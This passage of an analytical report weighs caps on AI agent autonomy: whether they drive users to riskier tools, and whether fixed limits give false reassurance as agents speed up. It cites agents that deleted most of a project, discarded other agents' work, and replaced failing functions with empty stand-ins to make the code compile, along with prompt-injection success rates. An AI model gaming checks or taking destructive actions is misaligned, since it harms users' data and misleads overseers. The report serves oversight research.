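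The hospitals in ROSTERS differed, so one company's experience with a cap may not reliably predict another's. Each company would do better to test the cap on its own work and to count near misses as well as disasters. Deaths were too blunt a measure to settle the question in iCOMPARE, and serious losses from agents may be too rare to compare within a single company. Deletions that somebody reversed from a backup are more useful to count, because they happen more often and could have ended badly.

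## Whether caps drive users to less cautious tools

A cap protects people only while they work under it. Users who can't stand an hourly stop or a stream of approval prompts can turn the cap off or take their work elsewhere. Critics argue that this displacement can cost more safety than the cap provides. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some users dislike the cap enough to leave it.
2. They have an uncapped option.
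3. That option is less safe than the tool they would have used if nobody had imposed the cap.
4. The people who leave add more risk than the cap removes among the people who stay.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Claude Code users can disable every permission prompt with one startup flag, and no provider can cap an open model that someone runs on their own computer. The last two premises are harder to establish and depend on how people leave capped tools.

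### Switching a cap off and changing provider

Users who switch off a cap inside a product keep the same model. If the cap was only an approval prompt, they are no worse off than if it had never existed, so switching it off cannot make the cap backfire.

Turning off a cap does more damage when it also removes another safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes how this happens with sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach. A sandbox can block legitimate work, such as running a program's tests. Many coding agents then ask the user whether to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these requests, some users disable the sandbox. In one report the study collected, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

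Users who switch providers get a different model with different safeguards. The new tool may be more dangerous than the old one, but if it is safer, the cap has reduced harm by driving users away.

### The break-even share

The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let the average harm per user of the original tool, without a cap, be 1. The cap cuts harm by a fraction *c* among those who stay, so each of them causes 1 − *c*. The alternative is *k* times as risky as the original uncapped tool, so each person who leaves causes *k*. If a share *s* of users leaves, the average harm is

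(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *sk*.

The cap backfires when this total is greater than 1. Compared with having no cap, each person who stays saves *c* and each person who leaves adds *k* − 1. The cap therefore backfires when *s*(*k* − 1) is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*, which rearranges to

*s* > *c* / (*k* − 1 + *c*).

If a cap prevents 30% of harm among users who stay and the alternative is three times as risky as the uncapped tool, the break-even share is 0.3/2.3, so the cap backfires if more than 13% of users leave. If the cap prevents half the harm and the alternative is only 1.5 times as risky, more than half the users would have to leave for it to backfire. If the alternative is as risky as the uncapped tool, *k* is 1 and the break-even share is 100%, so the cap reduces harm as long as anybody stays.

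The formula assumes that people who leave and people who stay would have been equally risky without the cap. If each person who leaves would have caused *r* times as much harm as each person who stays, the condition becomes

*s* > *c* / (*r*(*k* − 1) + *c*).

| Cap and alternative | Leavers half as risky | Equally risky | Leavers twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.3, *k* = 3 | 23% | 13% | 7% |
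| *c* = 0.5, *k* = 1.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| *k* = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who give agents long, ambitious jobs have the most reason to leave and may also have the most to lose, which would make *r* greater than 1. But users can also leave for routine work and come back for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes two engineers who do something similar with auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer. One uses it for all his own coding but goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code. The other checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. If people who bypass checks are equally selective, *r* is less than 1. Because users can move back and forth, *s* is better measured as a share of work than as a share of people.

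The share of users who leave also depends on how strict the cap is. Suppose average harm is 1 without a cap, and the alternative tool is three times as risky. A moderate cap that prevents 30% of harm among users who stay and drives away 5% would lower average harm to about 0.82. A stricter cap that prevents 50% of harm among users who stay but drives away 25% would raise it to about 1.13. The stricter cap would therefore backfire in this example, even though it works better for the users who stay.

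### How often users switch checks off

Many Claude Code users switch off its permission checks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some time either bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

Users also weaken the checks by writing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent to allowing every shell command, because an agent can use Python to do almost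 anything. Some of these users may believe they have approved one harmless program and that prompts still protect them from other commands.

The 62% figure overstates displacement because it includes anyone who once told the software to stop asking about one harmless command. The 25% figure is more useful, but it counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Some of those sessions may also have run inside an isolated environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in such an environment.

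The motive is also uncertain. One interviewed practitioner, who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, said blanket approval is appealing because otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Approval fatigue is a plausible reason for many others, but approval prompts can't drive away people who would never have accepted any check.

Suppose, however, that prompts caused all the bypassing, and that *s* is 25%. The cap would then backfire if *k* − 1 were greater than 3*c*. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If prompts reduce harm by the same proportion, the cap would backfire only if bypassing were at least 1.4 times as risky as using the product without prompts. If bypassing removes only the prompts, *k* is 1 and the cap does not backfire.

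The result is very different if users would otherwise have had automated review. In the same experiment, auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. Suppose a company that uses auto mode also requires a person to approve every action. Among employees who comply, the requirement stops six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode lets through, or about 5%. If an employee gets annoyed and bypasses all checks, all 1,053 commands go through, about nine times as many as with auto mode alone. With these figures, the requirement backfires if it leads more than 0.6% of employees to bypass all checks.

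More attentive reviewers would make the requirement more robust. If they caught half of what auto mode missed, the break-even share would be about 6%. But a company that already has a good automatic check should be wary of adding a tedious manual one. The manual check can prevent only the few failures that the automatic one misses, while each person who gives up on both loses nearly all their protection.

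### What reports of damaged files add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives examples of the harm that can follow when users turn protection off. It traces the causes of the incidents in 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data.

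The researchers conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The reports are good evidence that some people turn off checks and are harmed as a result, but they don't establish how often this happens, because people are more likely to post about a deleted drive than about an uneventful session with the same setting. Another 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not yet demonstrably harmed anyone.

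The study also attributes 130 reports to rigid policies, but that figure includes reports about policies that were too permissive, so it is not a count of users whom strict rules drove away. For example, letting an agent change any file in a project allowed some agents to overwrite stored passwords or discard unsaved work.

If unchecked sessions were much more dangerous, one might expect them to be heavily overrepresented among damage reports. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started with checks bypassed. This comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and the researchers counted automatic approval only when they judged it a cause. It gives little support to a high value of *k* but doesn't rule one out.

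### How much riskier another tool can be

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a test that compares both ways of leaving. The company tested coding agents on 72 scenarios in which an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read, and ran each scenario ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The table gives results for Claude Code and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

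| Product and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access | 19.03% |

In Codex, turning off automatic review made attacks about three times as likely to succeed. But the choice of product mattered more than the setting, because even with automatic review on, Codex was more vulnerable than Claude Code with its checks bypassed. On this measure, a cap that drove users from Claude Code to Codex could easily backfire, while one that drove them from Codex to Claude Code would make them safer.

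Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. The attacks had been optimised against one of its older models, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude. But Trajectory Labs replaced each company's browser connection with its own, so the test left out safeguards that real users would have had. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review before Anthropic published the figures.

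The test also measures only the danger from planted instructions, which contributed to 21 of the 290 file-damage reports, whereas the model's own wrong actions contributed to 130. A tool that resists attackers well could still misunderstand its user and delete the wrong folder, so *k* has to cover ordinary mistakes too.

None of these figures measures how many people change provider because of a cap. A company can see that a customer has stopped using its agent, but usually not what the customer uses instead. People also switch for a better model or a lower price. To isolate the effect of a cap, a provider could tighten it for a random selection of consenting users and record which agents everyone in the study used over the following weeks. In the meantime, restrictions on other online services give some idea of how people respond.

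### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to verify, through government identification or a commercial service, that visitors were adults. Many other states passed similar laws. One of the two largest pornography sites introduced age checks and the other did not, so visitors could prove their age or go to a competitor.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to estimate how people responded to state age-verification laws. It compared each state that had a law with a combination of states that didn't, to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the site that complied were down 51%, and searches for the one that didn't were up 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which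 can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%. The pattern held across 3,200 estimates that used different reasonable methods.

Both kinds of displacement appear here. Going to the other site is like changing provider, and using a VPN to appear to be in another state is like switching the cap off.

The percentages do not mean that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. If the first site originally had 100 searches and the second had 50, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 24, so fewer than half of the lost searches would have moved. Lang and colleagues think overall use probably fell.

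Some people evidently give up when they meet a restriction, and the break-even formula leaves them out. If a cap makes 10% of users stop using agents and do the work themselves without causing harm, the break-even share in the first example rises from 13% to 16%. But work done by hand has its own risks, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

Search data also cannot show whether a visitor was a child or an adult. Because the laws were meant to keep children out, they could still have achieved much of their purpose if most of the people who moved were adults protecting their privacy, but they would have failed if most were teenagers. For a cap on agents, it is equally important to know whether the users who leave are careful experts or people likely to lose data.

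The data measure searches, which are only a stand-in for visits. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), compared searches with separate estimates of website traffic from 2020 to 2025 and found that the two rose and fell together. This makes the shift between sites more credible, but it doesn't show that anyone came to more harm.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the ban. On the first two working days, Italian users who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a new version of their software. By the middle of the week, the difference had disappeared.

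Internet users in Italy quickly looked for ways around the block. Searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 points on a 100-point index on the first working day, and by an average of 20.6 points over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9.4%, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

A second study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), also found that VPN searches rose, then returned to their earlier level once the ban ended. Both studies counted searches by everyone in Italy, so neither can show how many developers used a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

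Kreitmeir and Raschky believe that output recovered because people found a way around the ban. This fits the timing, but some developers may instead have managed without ChatGPT for a while or switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also based on OpenAI's technology. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Copilot remained available throughout. The drop was also limited to new releases, and the researchers found no significant change in the developers' overall activity.

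People who got around the ban returned to the same chatbot, which matters most for the claim about backfiring. Their *k* was therefore close to 1, apart from any risk from the VPN. The ban may have been ineffective for them and wasted their time, but it gave them little reason to choose a more dangerous model.

Neither case shows how many users would leave capped agents. A ban gives people a stronger reason to look for an alternative than a prompt does, because it takes the tool away completely, but finding and installing a VPN takes more effort than adding a flag to a command. Both cases make the first two premises more believable, since many people respond to a restriction within days or months. They provide much less evidence about whether the alternative is more harmful.

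### Competition between developers

A developer may weaken its caps because it fears that customers will leave, even if none have. The change affects all users, including those who would have accepted the original caps.

Suppose two companies cap their agents' autonomy and have 50 customers each. A company that drops its cap loses five customers because of incidents the cap would have prevented. If only one company drops its cap, it also attracts ten customers from the other, so it ends up with 55 and its rival with 40. If both drop their caps, neither attracts customers from the other, and both end up with 45. Each company does better by dropping its cap whatever the other does, so both may drop their caps and end up worse off than if both had kept them. A rule requiring both to keep their caps would help the companies as well as their customers.

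Anthropic used a related argument when it changed its policy on developing more powerful models. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version allows more flexible responses.

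The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

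Pausing development is a much bigger step than capping how long an agent can run, but the argument has the same structure. It holds only if the pause shifts progress or customers to other developers and those developers are more dangerous. Anthropic made the change without first having to lose any customers, so its decision is evidence that fear of competition can weaken a safety commitment, but it doesn't show that keeping the commitment would have made the world less safe.

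Any company can argue that capping its own agents would drive users to less cautious tools. If two developers each refuse to slow down because they believe the other is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, and its customers would be safer if they switched to its competitor. An outside comparison of their safety records would help to settle which one is wrong, but each company's confidence in itself would not.

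### Whether shared rules would help

Shared rules address displacement most directly because they make the alternative less dangerous. In the first example, the cap backfired once 13% of users left for a tool three times as risky. If a common rule brought that tool down to 1.2 times the original risk, the cap would not backfire until 60% of users left. The rule could require that an agent running without approvals stay inside a sandbox, or that users be able to undo its changes, without imposing the same time limit on everyone.

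Many people in the industry accept that companies can't solve this problem alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Both companies would benefit if their competitors had to follow the same rules, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

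The age-verification laws show the limits of a shared rule. They applied to both of the large pornography sites, but only one complied, and searches for the other rose by almost half. A rule that only careful companies follow can widen the gap between them and less careful ones. A shared cap on agent autonomy would also miss agents that people run on their own computers.

Governments may also be slow to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Until regulators enforce common rules, a company setting a cap has to consider whether its users will switch to less cautious tools.

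### Buyers who want controls and defaults that keep users

Caps drive fewer users to less cautious tools when users prefer restrictions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused to give agents blanket permission and wanted to decide each time, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when they are in a hurry.

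Users often don't choose the tool themselves. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions altogether. One engineer began building a system in which a small model would approve routine actions and send sensitive ones to a person, but he stopped when Anthropic released auto mode. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

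Employers who can enforce a setting reduce *s*, at least on work computers. But these examples come from an article promoting Anthropic's auto mode, and Anthropic selected the customers in it. The examples also support automated controls more than frequent stops, since all the companies in the article moved towards fewer prompts.

A less annoying safeguard might also persuade users who have turned off all checks to accept some again. Anthropic designed auto mode partly for people who would otherwise disable every prompt. Anthropic says Gusto, a business software company, adopted the mode because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass checks entirely. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he had wanted the speed of bypassing checks without the risk of planted instructions, and that auto mode was the better choice.

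The default also affects users who never make a deliberate choice. When auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. People who weakened their protection with such a rule get an automatic check without having to find and delete the rule.

The file-damage researchers propose another way to remove the temptation. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent work on files without constant approval but holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive, irreversible actions, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and needed fewer responses from the user. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes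 in the other three. The researchers did not test whether people who had switched off their safeguards would adopt YoloFS.

Anthropic changed the default on only some of its plans, so comparing the plans could show whether users who bypassed the checks return to using them. The 25% figure for bypassed sessions predates most of the effects of that change. If the share has since fallen more on the plans with the new default than on the others, the default has probably drawn some users back. The comparison would have to exclude companies whose administrators already forbid bypassing, because their employees had no checks to switch back on.

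## Whether short limits give false reassurance as AI improves

A cap may protect users less each year, even if they all stay under it. Suppose a company keeps a 30-minute limit between reviews while its agents come to do far more in that time. The managers still consider the limit strict, so they cancel an outside audit and give the agents access to the payment system.

A fixed limit on AI autonomy backfires when people give up more protection because of it than it still provides. This could happen if agents become able to do more within the limit while people drop other safeguards, or accept more risk, because the limit exists. Each of these changes needs its own evidence. If agents improved but people kept their other safeguards and took no more risk, the limit would gradually stop having any effect, which is not a backfire. People who relied on the limit while agents stayed the same would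 have replaced one safeguard with another that still works, which may be a fair trade.

### Time horizon and wall-clock time

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

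To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

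METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. They look up less information and often write a piece of code in one go.

In February 2026 Anthropic compared METR's figures with its own records of Claude Code. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure measures how long the tasks take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs, so the two could describe the same amount of work. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do nearly five hours of human work in 42 minutes. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that even the boldest users were allowing the agent only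 about a seventh of what it could handle.

Anthropic also warns against comparing them directly, partly because METR's tests involve no interruptions and no real consequences. It still believes users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when a new model came out. They then shortened somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

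In these records, a one-hour cap on turns would have interrupted fewer than one in 1,000, so a time limit can look stricter than it is.

### How work grows inside a fixed limit

An agent can do more in the same half hour if a better model solves problems the old one could not or produces its output faster. Several agents can also share the job. A series of short runs can add up to a long project if the agent leaves notes for the next run.

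Speed and number both multiply the work that AI agents can do within a time limit. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes. One agent that works four times as fast as a person could do two hours of human work in that time. Twenty agents that each work ten times as fast as a person could do 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, but only if no agent ever had to wait for another.

To allow for waiting, let *T* be the limit in hours, *s* the speed of each agent relative to a person, *n* the number of agents, and *q* the share of the work that agents have to do in sequence. In a job of *W* human hours, the sequential part takes *qW*/*s* hours and the rest takes (1 − *q*)*W*/(*sn*). Both have to fit within *T*, so the largest possible job is

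*W* = *sT* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*).

| Share of the work that must happen in sequence | Human hours of work that 20 agents complete in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 34 |
| 25% | 17 |
| 50% | 10 |

Even if half the work must be done in sequence, the 20 agents do about five times as much as the single slower agent.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so solving them all would not count as a longer time horizon. The distinction matters less to a reviewer, who has to check all thousand answers.

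If a program starts a new run every 30 minutes and passes on the notes from the last one, agents can continue a project indefinitely without any run exceeding its time limit. Requiring a person to restart the work restores some control, but only if that person looks at what the agents have done.

A cap on task length does not loosen in the same way, because it is measured in human hours. If agents may take on only jobs that a person would finish in an hour, a faster agent finishes sooner but cannot take on a bigger job. A company could still assign a hundred such jobs at once, so the total would need a separate limit.

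### What the measurements show

METR's results support the claim that models can complete longer tasks, but the results have become less precise as models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from five to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to find the upper limit of its ability.

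In May 2026 METR added an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's November update to its time horizon plot added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. An agent with a long horizon on programming tasks may therefore do far less in an hour of other work.

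A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can make it much harder for AI or barely harder, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, difficulty hardly changed between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with each multiplication of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that raises its cap on task length from three minutes to 30 may see little change in how often its agents fail, and wrongly expect the same when it raises the cap to five hours.

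A more basic objection is that METR's charts greatly overstate what agents achieve at work, where tasks are messier than in a test. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mainly from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail.

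If Naam is right, better models weaken the effect of a fixed limit more slowly than METR's figures suggest. But his objection is about the length of tasks agents can finish, and a company can also increase the work done between reviews by running more agents on short tasks.

### The conversion of Bun

A project from May 2026 shows how much work many agents can do in a short time. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using up to 64 agents at once to convert more than half a million lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

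If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, the agents did 6,000 human hours of work in 264 hours, or about 23 per hour. Under a one-hour cap, each review would have covered more than half a working week. Split among 64 agents, those 23 hours come to only about 20 minutes of human work per agent. That figure is rough, because 64 was the peak and many of the agents were reviewing code instead of writing it. But it suggests the project went quickly because it used many agents, not because each one was fast.

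At their busiest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, a person who stopped them after half an hour would have had about 39,000 new lines to read.

The project did not depend on any single agent working for a long time. Before the conversion began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude saved the conclusions in a guide. Agents then recorded in a second file how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The agents that translated the code worked from both files, so a limit on each agent's running time would not necessarily have limited the project.

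A half-hour limit would also have come too late for one early problem. About two minutes after Sumner started the full conversion, agents sharing a folder began interfering with one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. In both cases he was watching the work and could intervene without waiting for a scheduled stop.

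Sumner works for Anthropic, and the estimate of a year's work for three engineers is his own. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic was using it but not how much labour it saved. The project also suited parallel work unusually well, because it consisted of 1,448 files to translate and came with tests that made over a million checks. The team has since fixed all 19 known faults that the new version introduced. Agents would probably get much less done in an hour on a less orderly project.

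### When a weakening cap becomes harmful

The data leak discussed earlier starts at a random moment and continues until a person next checks. If a job takes eight hours and a person always checks at the end, the leak lasts four hours on average. A cap that adds a check every hour cuts that average to half an hour. But if agents become eight times as fast, they finish the same job in an hour, and the cap adds no checks.

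Let *L* be the length of the job and *T* the time between checks, with *L* a whole multiple of *T*. The cap reduces the average leak to a fraction *T*/*L* of what it would have been. Now suppose that people relax other safeguards because of the cap, and that this increases harm by a fraction *r*. The cap backfires if (1 + *r*)*T*/*L* is greater than 1, which means

*r* > *L*/*T* − 1.

| Speed of the agents | Length of the job | Harm the hourly cap prevents | Extra harm from relaxed safeguards needed for a backfire |
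|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 hours | 87.5% | More than 700% |
| Twice as fast | 4 hours | 75% | More than 300% |
| Four times as fast | 2 hours | 50% | More than 100% |
| Eight times as fast | 1 hour | None | Any increase |

Suppose the managers cancel an audit because they have a cap, and that this doubles the harm. With the original agents, the company still suffers only a quarter of the harm it would have suffered with the audit and no cap. When the agents are four times as fast, it suffers as much harm as if it had never introduced the cap, and when they are eight times as fast, it suffers twice as much. Cancelling the audit was reasonable at first and became harmful because nobody reconsidered it.

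If the company instead gives faster agents bigger jobs that still take eight hours each, the cap continues to prevent 87.5% of the harm, as long as the reviewer notices a leak just as reliably when there is more work to check.

### Whether people relax because a limit exists

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make people feel safe without protecting them. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people for tasks that research has found they do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the rules also legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the system. He proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned.

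Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and make a similar complaint about agents. They write that governance frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. Companies tell users to check an agent's output and prevent harm, but their products almost never provide the means.

Green's argument applies to a cap if the limit helps an agent win approval it would not otherwise have received. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision illustrates this reasoning. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided the score was not the deciding factor, and it accepted the tool partly because of the judge's role. But the court might have accepted the tool on other grounds, and a survey of policies likewise cannot show what agencies would have done without those policies.

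A cap also creates somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. She took the name from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but wrote that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

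Someone who clicks "continue" every half hour is on record as approving work they may not have had time to read. If a company expects that person to be blamed for failures, it has less reason to pay for better safeguards. But reviewers who expect blame might read more carefully or refuse to continue. Elish's cases show who took the blame for failures, but not whether companies then spent less on safety.

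Road safety researchers have tested a similar idea, risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to new car safety rules by driving more dangerously, which offset the benefit. But in a 2019 review, Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little evidence that bicycle helmets have this effect. Of the 23 studies they reviewed, 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it.

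Findings about cyclists may not apply to managers, who often have to choose openly between safeguards because each one costs money. There is some evidence that people who use agents trade one safeguard for another. Most respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permissions to an isolated agent, which is sensible if the isolation works.

In several tests during 2026, the isolation meant to contain AI agents failed. These failures are only indirect evidence about caps, because isolation restricts what an agent can reach, whereas a cap restricts how long or how far it can work. They also do not show that anyone had dropped other safeguards because isolation was in place.

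An experiment that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2018 comes closer to testing false reassurance. Participants had to forecast students' test scores and could choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm. They chose it much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them made little difference.

If managers respond to caps in the same way, a limit that hardly restricts an agent could reassure them about as much as a strict one. But the participants had some control themselves, while a manager only knows that someone else has it. The participants were also right to be more willing to use the algorithm, because it made better forecasts than they did.

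### Keeping a limit up to date

A company can revise its cap on a schedule to keep it from becoming outdated, but a yearly review may be too slow. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says METR's original chart showed, they become eight times as long in a year. Productivity can also change quickly. When METR investigated Anthropic in late 2026, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for a previous model. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they may be far too high. Still, a company would be wise to review its cap whenever it adopts a new model, runs more agents at once or gives them more access, rather than wait for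 a fixed date.

The company could instead tie the limit to the amount of work. Suppose it wants each review to cover at most four hours of human work. One agent working at four times human speed could run for an hour. Twenty agents working at ten times human speed, without waiting for one another, would have to stop every 72 seconds. Such frequent stops could make reviewers careless and disrupt the work. A more practical option would be to run fewer agents, or to require a stop after a certain number of deleted files, payments or outside messages, a limit that does not loosen when agents get faster.

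Published time horizons are a poor basis for setting the exact limit. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the lower end. METR also says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that it does not evaluate every model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. A company would learn more by measuring how much its own agents get done between reviews.

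An outdated limit can still be worth keeping, because a limit that rarely applies does little harm and occasionally helps, as long as people keep their other safeguards. A one-hour cap would have interrupted very few Claude Code turns in early 2026, though those few came from some of the most ambitious uses. The same cap would stop an agent that had spent an hour changing the wrong database.

A company can also use a cap alongside monitoring. Sumner watched the conversion of Bun himself and relied on automated tests and on agents whose only job was to find faults. Of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its public API, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

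These protections do not depend on a time limit, but they may be weaker on harder work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. It notes that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps. A cap may therefore be most useful on long, complex jobs, where people are otherwise less involved.

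### What would show false reassurance

The clearest evidence that a cap had led a company to relax would be a record that the company removed a safeguard, or gave its agents more access, because of the cap. Investigators could check budget requests, risk assessments and managers' approvals of new uses for such records, such as a note that nobody needs to review the logs because the agents stop every 30 minutes. To show that the reassurance was false, they would also have to find that the cap prevented less harm than the log reviews had.

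A decline in a company's oversight after it introduced a cap would not prove that the cap was the cause, because people also step in less when agents get better. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

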